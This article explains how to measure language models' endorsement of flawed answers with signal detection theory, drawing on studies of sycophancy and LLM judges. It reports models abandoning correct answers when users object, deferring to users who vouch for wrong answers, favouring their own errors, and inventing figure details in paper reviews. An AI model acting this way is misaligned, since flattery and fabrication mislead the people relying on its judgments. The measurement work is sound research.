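A model may endorse a user's mistake because it doesn't know better or because it gives in to the user. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, tried to separate the two by asking each multiple-choice question twice. The first time, the model answered without pressure from the user. The second time, the user objected to its answer without proposing another, for example by saying that most people disagreed.

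They tested three models in six languages, with 100 questions per language from each of two datasets. The table gives their results for the general-knowledge questions, averaged over languages and four kinds of objection.

| Model | Right, kept | Right, changed | Wrong, kept | Wrong, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 32% | 8% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 28% | 11% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61% | 19% | 6% | 14% |

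Pokharel and Agrawal call a change from a right answer "true sycophancy" and a change from a wrong one "uninformed deference". Most of Llama's changes started from wrong answers, while most of Qwen's and GPT's started from right ones, a difference that a single rate of changed answers would not show.

Higher accuracy did not reliably make a model less likely to abandon correct answers. Qwen was most accurate in English, at 73%, but abandoned 63% of its correct English answers. In Japanese, it was right 52% of the time and abandoned 25% of its correct answers. GPT-5.4 mini, however, was the most accurate model and the least likely to abandon a correct answer.

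The names of the four categories don't describe their contents exactly. If questions have four options, a model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest gets half of the questions right, and a third of its correct answers are lucky guesses. If it then changes one of those guesses, it has not abandoned any knowledge. "Uninformed deference" covers every change from a wrong answer, but some of those changes may have been corrections, since the user never suggested an alternative. Models may also change some answers just because someone asks again.

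Huang and Zhang controlled for this last possibility by replaying each conversation with the user's comment deleted. Their counter task also has a known answer, so they could tell whether the model was making a correction or giving in to the user.

Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 both often changed their answers when a user objected, but in different ways. Sonnet usually redid the calculation. Only 15% of its replies showed calculations when the user didn't object, but 70% to 91% did after most of the polite objections, and the large majority of the replies with calculations after those objections reached the right answer. Haiku mostly switched without showing work. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, Haiku abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones.

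So a low d′ could mean that the model never did the work needed to find the errors. Sonnet could recalculate but seldom did until someone objected. Asking a model to redo the calculation before it judges is an easy way to test for this.

### When the user vouches for the wrong answer

Huang and Zhang also found out by accident what happens when a user agrees with a mistake. They had planted wrong answers with no working shown, and because of a wording error, a line meant to oppose those answers endorsed them instead.

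When the user made no comment, Sonnet corrected 11% of the wrong answers and Haiku corrected 41%. When the user endorsed the wrong answer, both rates fell to about zero.

When the user didn't comment on the planted answer, Sonnet kept about 98% of the correct answers and 89% of the wrong ones, which gives a modest d′ of about 0.8. When the user endorsed the answer, Sonnet kept nearly 100% of the wrong ones, which left almost no room for it to keep correct answers more often than wrong ones. A tester who saw only the replies to endorsed answers could easily conclude that Sonnet had no ability to find the errors.

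The evidence is limited to two models and one type of arithmetic, and Huang and Zhang had not planned this comparison. Still, it suggests that if an endorsement test presents each item as something the user believes, the tester should also run it without any sign of the user's opinion. If d′ rises when the opinion is removed, the model was probably deferring to the user. If d′ stays near zero, deference to that opinion is unlikely to be the main cause.

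### When the answer format hides the difference

The form of the answer can also affect how much a test reveals. Huang and Zhang had models judge whether people's actions in short stories were wrong, then raised an objection and asked for the verdict again. When Haiku could answer freely and finish with a verdict, it changed its verdict 22 percentage points more often after an objection than after no comment. When it had to answer yes or no, the difference was only 4 points. A tester who used only the yes/no version would have thought that the objection hardly mattered. This is not a change in d′, however, because the stories had no answer key.

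Pressure from the user could also change how often a model answered "yes", regardless of what the question meant. Huang and Zhang asked both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model answers yes to exactly one of these. When the user was certain of the opposite view, the sum of Sonnet 4.6's two yes-rates was 26 points lower than when the user made no comment. Such a shift can push both H and F close to zero, where a test of ordinary size can't distinguish them.

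### Choosing between a correct and a flawed version

Two-alternative forced choice is one way to avoid relying on the model's threshold for saying yes. It
 presents the correct and flawed versions of an item together and asks the model which is correct. The model has to pick one, even if it would endorse both or neither when judging each separately.

In the equal-variance model, the evidence for the correct version is higher by d′ on average. Each version's evidence has a standard deviation of 1, so if the two vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of √2. The model picks correctly whenever the difference is above zero, so:

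proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

If a model picks the correct version 76% of the time, then z(0.76) = 0.71 and d′ = 1.41 × 0.71, or about 1.0.

In a forced choice between random pairs, the proportion correct also equals the AUC, even if the two distributions have different widths. The earlier model with widely spread evidence for correct items would be right about 70% of the time on this test, even though its yes/no d′ was 0 at a low bar.

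Forced choice also estimates d′ more precisely than a yes/no test when a model endorses nearly everything. With 100 pairs and a true d′ of 0, the standard error of the forced-choice estimate is 0.18. A yes/no test with 100 items per class has a standard error of 0.30 if the model endorses 95% of both classes.

However, the model may favour one version because of its position. Suppose a model has a d′ of 1 but favours the first version by the equivalent of 1.5 standard deviations of evidence.

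| Position of the correct version | Proportion correct | d′ from this order alone |
|---|---|---|
| First | 96% | 2.5 |
| Second | 36% | −0.5 |
| Both orders, averaged | 66% | 0.6 |

Showing every pair in both orders prevents the worst errors, but the averaged proportion still gives too low a value. The correct calculation uses the two orders separately:

d′ = [z(proportion correct when first) + z(proportion correct when second)] / √2

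In this case the formula gives (1.77 − 0.35)/1.41, or 1.0. The formula doesn't help if the model always picks the first version. The model would then be right 100% of the time in one order and 0% in the other, and we couldn't judge its ability from its choices.

Position preferences occur in current models and can depend on the format. GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first-listed verdict when Huang and Zhang let it answer freely, but towards the last-listed one in yes/no questions and lettered choices.

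A model that does better in forced choice than in a yes/no test has some usable information about the errors, but this doesn't prove that the yes/no format was hiding an ability. Seeing the two versions together shows the model where they differ, which may make the error easier to find. The versions also share a topic and most of their wording, so anything that makes one look doubtful may affect the other equally and cancel out. If the evidence for the two versions has a correlation of 0.5, a model with a yes/no d′ of 1 would choose correctly 84% of the time, and the formula would convert that to a d′ of 1.41.

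The term "forced choice" can be confusing because Huang and Zhang use it for a lettered choice between two verdicts on a single action. In that format, the model's bar for endorsing an action still affects its answers, because it can lean towards "acceptable" for every action. The √2 formula applies only when the model sees both versions at once.

### Confidence in its own answers

Some studies report meta-d′, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones, whereas d′ measures how well the verdicts separate correct items from flawed ones. If a model correctly rejects a flawed item, high confidence in that verdict would count in its favour on meta-d′.

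Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, define meta-d′ as the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. An ideal observer bases its confidence on all the evidence available for its verdict. The evidence limits how informative confidence can normally be, so meta-d′ must be compared with d′:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the available evidence, and a lower ratio means they reflect only part of it. Without this comparison, a model could appear better than another at judging its own answers when it was only better at the task.

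Servajean and Servajean asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 to judge whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a sentence was missing a "the". The models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so confidence was informative in every case but never ideal.

The missing-word task shows why d′ and M-ratio need separate names. GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model, so it was much better at noticing the deletion. Its M-ratio was also higher, but Servajean and Servajean considered the differences too uncertain to call meaningful.

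*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* computed the same ratio for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the log-probability of each answer as its confidence. The ratios ranged from 0.85 to 1.05. Mistral had the highest d′, 1.60, and the lowest ratio.

As in Cacioli's earlier study, this d′ compares the model's own right and wrong answers, so it already measures confidence. Since the same log-probabilities determine both d′ and meta-d′, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ should be 1 whenever the equal-variance assumption holds. Mistral's distributions had the most unequal widths of any model's, which may be why its ratio was low.

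The paper recommends choosing models by M-ratio when a system will answer only if it is confident. It reports that when each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, Gemma was right 77% of the time and Mistral 71%. But Gemma started at 60% and Mistral at 43%, so being selective raised Gemma's accuracy by 17 points and Mistral's by 28. Mistral's confidence therefore did more to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, despite its lower M-ratio.

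The M-ratio is little help when d′ is near zero, because it divides by d′. The confidence ratings may still be useful. Suppose a model endorses every item, with 95% confidence for each correct one and 80% for each flawed one. Its verdicts don't distinguish correct items from flawed ones, but its ratings separate them perfectly. A tester can detect this by combining verdict and confidence into one rating scale and calculating the AUC.

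## How should an endorsement test be built and reported?

If the flawed items in a test are also longer, older or more oddly worded than the correct ones, a model can separate them without noticing any errors. The safest design pairs each flawed item with a correct one that differs only in the error.

### Items that differ only in the error

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, built a matched test for one error, which is citing a document that a newer one has replaced. They needed no human labels because they used the public index of internet technical standards, which records every replacement and its date. Each question asks which document specifies something as of a given date, and each answer cites one document. The judge sees the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old document and the newer one.

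For each of 48 replacements, they wrote a flawed answer that cites the old document after its replacement. They compared it with three kinds of correct answer:

- **Earlier date:** the same answer, but the question's date falls before the replacement
- **Successor:** an answer that cites the new document
- **Decoy:** an answer that cites an older document which a newer one updated but did not replace

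Shah and colleagues take the share of replaced citations that a judge catches (1 − F) and subtract the share of correct answers that it wrongly calls out of date (1 − H). The result is H − F.

In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 replaced citations, about as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro caught in the main run (43). But it objected to old documents whatever the date, so it also objected to 43 of the 48 earlier-date answers, and subtracting that rate left a score of −2 percentage points.

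The next table gives d′ for the same 48 flawed answers compared with each kind of correct answer, calculated from the published counts with the log-linear correction.

| Judge | Successor | Earlier date | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.51 | 3.95 | 2.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.53 | 3.53 | 2.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.04 | 2.19 | 1.59 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2.68 | 2.68 | 1.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.17 | −0.10 | not tested |

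A d′ therefore belongs to a model and an item set together. Within each row the judge and the flawed answers stay the same, yet d′ changes by more than 1 in every case. (Most of the values above 2.6 rest on an empty cell, so their exact size depends on the correction.)

Even carefully matched flawed answers and decoys can differ in ways that help a judge tell them apart. A replacement usually repeats much of the old document's abstract, while an update usually doesn't, so a judge could have separated some flawed answers from decoys by how similar the two documents looked. Shah and colleagues noticed this only after the runs. Some decoys also have debatable labels, because the update introduced a new version of a protocol that a reader might reasonably prefer.

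The scoring rule matters as much as the items. Shah and colleagues counted an objection as a rejection only if it was that the cited document was out of date. Gemini objected to 22 of the 48 successor answers, but never for that reason. If every objection counted, its d′ for those answers would fall from 3.53 to 1.32. The narrow rule suits a tester who wants to know whether the judge understands that one document can replace another, but a tester who will discard every answer the judge objects to should count all objections.

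### When only the flawed items are scored

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and had two models review them. The models detected 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary reviewing prompt and 22.2% when instructed to cross-check numbers, figures and references.

These rates give F, which fell from 0.879 to 0.778, but the study has no H. The papers without inserted errors received only the ordinary prompt, and Alharbi used those reviews to study the scores the models gave. Nobody counted how often a review objected to a sound passage.

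The models could have become better at noticing errors or just stricter. If they endorsed 95% of sound passages under both prompts, d′ rose from 0.47 to 0.88. If d′ stayed at 0.47 and they only became stricter, their endorsement rate for sound passages fell from 95% to 89%.

Random complaints alone are unlikely to explain the detections, because a detection counted only if the review identified both the location and the nature of the error. But the new instruction also directed the models to the kinds of mismatch that Alharbi had planted, and it could have led them to invent more of these. The models often invented details in these reviews, and half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway.

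Catches and wrongful objections can rise together. In Shah and colleagues' test, judges received a record of replacements with half of the entries missing. GPT-5.5 caught only 9 of the 24 replaced citations whose entries were missing. When warned that the record was incomplete, it caught 23, but it also wrongly flagged 8 of 48 decoys, up from 0.

Alharbi's materials could supply the missing rate. Each inserted error replaced an original passage, so the unaltered papers already contain the matched correct items. A tester would have to run both prompts on those papers and count how often a review disputes the original passage. Until someone does that, the study shows that the models catch more errors with the instruction but still miss about 78%. That is useful to a conference, but it doesn't show that the models became better at noticing errors.

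### Whose errors, and how hard are they?

Detection in Alharbi's study varied widely by type of error. Given only the text and the ordinary prompt, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of the invalid statistical claims and 36% of the numbers that contradicted each other, while Qwen2.5-VL caught 28% and 1%. Neither caught any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. A test made up mostly of reversed trends would therefore show little difference between the two models. A tester should report the number of items and F for each type of error.

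The source of the errors also matters. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models answered questions about medical images and then checked their own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the share of wrong answers accepted was higher than the share of right answers rejected.

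A lenient model would accept many wrong answers whatever their source, so Jin and colleagues also had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had produced them. Their analysis adjusted for differences in how lenient the models were and how convincing their mistakes were. All six were still more likely to accept their own errors than the other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53.

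Suppose a model accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers and 90% of correct answers, which gives a d′ of 1.03. If its odds of accepting its own wrong answers were 2.32 times as high as for other models' wrong answers, it would accept 78% of them and d′ would fall to 0.52. If the odds were 8.53 times as high, it would accept 93% of them and d′ would be −0.18.

This calculation keeps H at 0.90, but H might rise too. The comparison between models used only wrong answers, so it can't show whether a model finds its own errors harder to notice or has a lower threshold for endorsing answers that resemble its own. Another experiment by Jin and colleagues favours the first explanation. They had models solve the questions again without seeing the wrong answer, and 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it.

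A model's own mistakes are realistic test items, but the questions it got wrong are probably harder than the ones it got right, so the right and wrong answers would differ in difficulty as well as correctness. A better set would use each question twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong answer that some model really gave. The wrong answers should come from the system that the judge will check. If the judge will check its own answers, testing it on other models' errors will probably make it look better than it is.

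### Keeping the wording the same

Small changes in wording can shift the endorsement rate substantially. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models on questions that ended in a tag such as "right?" or "maybe?". Models agreed with the user 27.3 percentage points more often, on average, when the tag was "maybe?". If a tester used "maybe?" for correct items and "right?" for flawed ones, a model that could not tell them apart could endorse 77% and 50%, and its d′ would appear to be about 0.75. Correct and flawed items therefore need the same wording, and repeating the whole test with a second wording shows how much the result depends on that choice.

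Published counts let other people check what a change of wording did. Braun reports the counts in all four cells for each version of each question. In a task on classifying definitions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 61% with a neutral question, 57% with a yes/no question and 55% when the question began "Do you agree". The counts give d′ values of 1.06, 0.90 and 1.09 and c values of −1.24, −1.53 and −2.03, so the wording mainly made the model readier to say yes.

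### Sorting replies that are neither yes nor no

Testers need a rule for sorting free-text replies into endorsements and non-endorsements. In some replies, the model will praise part of an answer and doubt the rest, or discuss the topic without reaching a verdict. How testers classify these replies can change d′ and c considerably.

Suppose a model judges 100 correct and 100 flawed items. It endorses 70 of the correct items, rejects 10 and does neither for 20. It endorses 30 of the flawed items, rejects 30 and does neither for 40.

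| Treatment of "neither" | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as not endorsing | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Counted as endorsing | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Left out | 0.875 | 0.50 | 1.15 | −0.58 |

The same 200 replies could thus describe a model with no lean or a very lenient one. Leaving out the unclear replies gives the highest d′ here. Twice as many of the unclear replies are about flawed items as about correct ones.

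Such imbalances are common in real data. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. These figures imply that dropping every hedged answer would lower the error rate from about 44% to 40% without improving any answer. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a study of political censorship in models, counted partial help as a non-refusal in its main measure. Counting it as unhelpful instead widened the gap between requests about China and other requests from 18.4 to 32.3 points. The same change hardly affected another result in the study, so testing the alternatives is the only way to tell whether the scoring rule matters.

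The people or models sorting the replies must also be able to apply the rule. When Cheng and colleagues had two annotators use four labels (not affirming, explicitly affirming, implicitly affirming, and neutral), the annotators agreed on only 49% of replies, with a kappa of 0.31. The published rates include only replies with an explicit position, and on those the annotators agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) later kept the same formula but expanded the label definitions to correct misclassifications, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

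Tone is separate from endorsement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a common measure of social sycophancy flagged almost all human-written replies as validating after they were rewritten to acknowledge the other person's view. A sorter that treats courtesy as agreement would raise both H and F, making the model seem readier to endorse than it is.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a reply that declines a request also rejects the claim behind it. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) used a judge model to score 8,830 replies from Gemini models for sycophancy and for whether they refused. About 94% of the mildly or moderately sycophantic replies still counted as refusals. So did a reply with the highest possible sycophancy score, which assured a user that a colour they claimed to have invented was a breakthrough. Keough attributes much of the mismatch to prompts that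 asked for nothing harmful, which left the model with nothing to refuse. The results also suggest that unclear cases need the most checking. Four judge models' sycophancy scores differed by an average of 1.66 points on a five-point scale for moderately sycophantic replies, compared with 0.14 for clean ones.

An endorsement test should count outright refusals and unreadable replies separately. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) classified every response before scoring any of them. Five of its eight models gave usable answers more than 97% of the time, but one did so only 37.1% of the time. A d′ calculated from the usable third of a model's replies might be a poor guide to the rest. Shah and colleagues scored each unreadable reply as a mistake by the judge, either endorsing a flawed answer or rejecting a correct one. This lowers d′, which is sensible when an unreadable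 reply is useless to the person relying on the judge, but it mixes formatting problems with failure to notice errors.

### Errors in the answer key

Suppose a model endorses 95% of correct items and 10% of flawed ones, so its d′ is 1.64 + 1.28 = 2.93. Now suppose a tenth of the items labelled flawed are in fact correct. The model endorses 95% of those, and the measured false-alarm rate becomes:

F = 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.185

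The measured d′ falls to 1.64 + 0.90 = 2.54, and c moves from −0.18 to −0.37. The model looks less able and more lenient because it correctly judged items that were mislabelled in the answer key. If a tenth of the items labelled correct were also flawed, d′ would fall further, to 2.0.

Wrong labels lower d′ less for weaker models. A model with an H of 0.80 and an F of 0.40 has a d′ of 1.09, and the first kind of label error would lower it only to 0.99. Wrong labels therefore shrink the measured differences between models, and they distort tests of strong models the most.

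Labels can be wrong even when the test's builders planted the errors themselves. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, four of which test judges or the reward models used in training. They repeatedly found planted errors that did not make a response worse overall. For example, one benchmark pairs a deliberately brief "good" response with a detailed "bad" one, and the brevity can do more harm than the planted flaw.

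Land and Bikel find mislabelled items using the answers of 114 models. Stronger models agree with the answer key more often than weaker models do when an item is sound, but tend to agree with it less often when the item is mislabelled. For each item, Land and Bikel fit one curve in which very strong models always match the key and another in which they never do, then rank the items by how much better the second curve fits. Of the 200 highest-ranked items, 95% were mislabelled according to a reference check that combined several strong models' judgments.

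The method can't tell a wrong label from an error that fools every strong model, and items with such errors may be the most valuable in an endorsement test. It works best for choosing which items people should check, and testers should not use it to delete items automatically.

Correcting errors in test items can change scores substantially. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, and tested eight models on both versions. Accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points overall and by 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had been wrong.

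### How many items are enough?

If a model endorses 90% of the items in both classes and each class has 100 items, the standard error of d′ is 0.24. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of items, so halving the standard error takes four times as many, or 400 per class. The 95% interval then shrinks from ±0.47 to ±0.24.

The next table gives the number of items needed per class for an interval of ±0.24 at other endorsement rates, again assuming that the model endorses both classes equally often.

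| Endorsement rate | Items per class |
|---|---|
| 50% | 215 |
| 80% | 280 |
| 90% | 400 |
| 95% | 610 |
| 99% | 1,900 |

A small pilot gives a rough endorsement rate to plan with. If that rate is 99%, changing the format usually takes less work than writing 1,900 pairs. For example, the test could ask for graded confidence or for a choice between the two versions.

Comparing two models, or one model under two prompts, requires more precise estimates of d′ than measuring one model under one prompt. If each d′ has a standard error of 0.12 and the estimates are independent, their difference has a standard error of 0.17. Using the same items for both usually reduces this, because an unusually hard item lowers both estimates. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.12.

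A very small test may be unable to show an effect. Shah and colleagues tested the incomplete record with 24 pairs. They point out that at least six judgments would have to change, all in the same direction, for an exact test to reach the usual 5% level.

Rewording or repeating an item does not create a new one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases, and cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Repeated runs can still be worthwhile, since *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that in comparisons between models, variation between runs typically caused more noise than the choice of questions. Running 20 or 30 items several times is enough to find out how much a particular model's answers vary from run to run.

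### A complete report with invented numbers

Suppose a company wants a model to check customer-service answers about refunds. The tester writes 400 pairs of answers. The flawed version gives a wrong figure in half of the pairs and leaves out a condition in the other half. Brackets in the table show 95% intervals.

| What to report | Result |
|---|---|
| "Yes" response | Accepting the answer as correct |
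| Correct answers endorsed | 372 of 400, H = 93.0% (90.1% to 95.1%) |
| Flawed answers endorsed | 148 of 400, F = 37.0% (32.4% to 41.8%) |
| Replies that did neither | 9 for correct answers and 31 for flawed ones, counted as not endorsing |
| Correction | Log-linear, applied to both rates |
| d′ | 1.80 (1.58 to 2.02) |
| c | −0.57 (−0.68 to −0.46) |

The calculation runs as follows:

- corrected H = 372.5/401 = 0.929, so z(H) = 1.47
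- corrected F = 148.5/401 = 0.370, so z(F) = −0.33
- d′ = 1.47 + 0.33 = 1.80
- c = −½(1.47 − 0.33) = −0.57
- standard error of d′ = √(0.0089 + 0.0041) = 0.114

The intervals for H and F are Wilson intervals, which stay between 0 and 1 and work better than the simplest formula when a rate is near 0 or 1. The intervals for d′ and c use the variance formula, but with real data, a bootstrap that resamples whole pairs would be better. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell if a teammate was an AI, similarly reports Wilson intervals for both rates and a bootstrap interval for d′. It reports "Not sure" replies separately.

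The first row of the table is necessary because the sign of c depends on which response counts as "yes".

How the tester scores the 40 unclear replies makes little difference to d′, which would be 1.79 if they counted as endorsements and 1.90 if the tester left them out. The criterion would move from −0.57 to −0.76 in the first case and −0.70 in the second. The model leans towards endorsing under every rule, but the size of the lean depends partly on the rule.

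A report should give d′ separately for each kind of error. Suppose the model endorsed 186 of the 200 correct answers in each half, 40 of the 200 answers with a wrong figure, and 108 of the 200 with a missing condition. Then d′ is 2.30 for wrong figures and 1.36 for missing conditions. The overall d′ of 1.80 applies only to an even mix of the two.

To decide whether to use the model, the company needs to know what share of answers are correct in practice and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 90% of real answers are correct, rejecting a correct answer wastes 1 unit of staff time, and endorsing a flawed one wastes 10.

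expected cost per answer = 0.9 × 0.07 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.37 × 10 = 0.063 + 0.370 = 0.43

Endorsing every answer would give an average loss of 1.00 per answer, and rejecting every answer would give 0.90. The model therefore avoids more than half of the loss, even though endorsing everything would match its 90% accuracy on this mix. Given the uncertainty about F alone, the model's loss could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.48. If all the real errors were missing conditions, it would be 0.60.

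The company could also make the model stricter. In the equal-variance model, the cheapest bar is at:

c = ln[(1 − p) × cost of endorsing a flawed item / (p × cost of rejecting a correct item)] / d′

With these numbers, c is ln(1/0.9)/1.80, or +0.06. At that criterion, the predicted H is 0.80, the predicted F is 0.17, and the expected cost falls to 0.35. The company would have to test the stricter version on the same pairs, because a new prompt may also change d′ and the equal-variance prediction could be wrong.

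*VeRA* (2026) shows how large this trade-off can be. It uses a judge to screen automatically generated maths problems, and a problem passes if the judge classifies enough of five proposed answers correctly. On 50 competition problems, requiring four out of five let through one bad problem and rejected three good ones. Requiring all five let through no bad problems but rejected 14 good ones. The stricter rule therefore kept out one more bad problem and lost 11 more good ones, so it is better only if accepting a bad problem does more than 11 times as much harm as losing a good one. That ratio is very uncertain because it rests on a single bad problem.

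Finally, the tester should publish the result for each item, along with the exact prompt, the model version and the sampling settings. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes item-level results in its checklist so that others can check a comparison. Readers of an endorsement test can also use these results to remove disputed items, sort the unclear replies by a different rule, or recalculate d′ for the type of error that matters to them.
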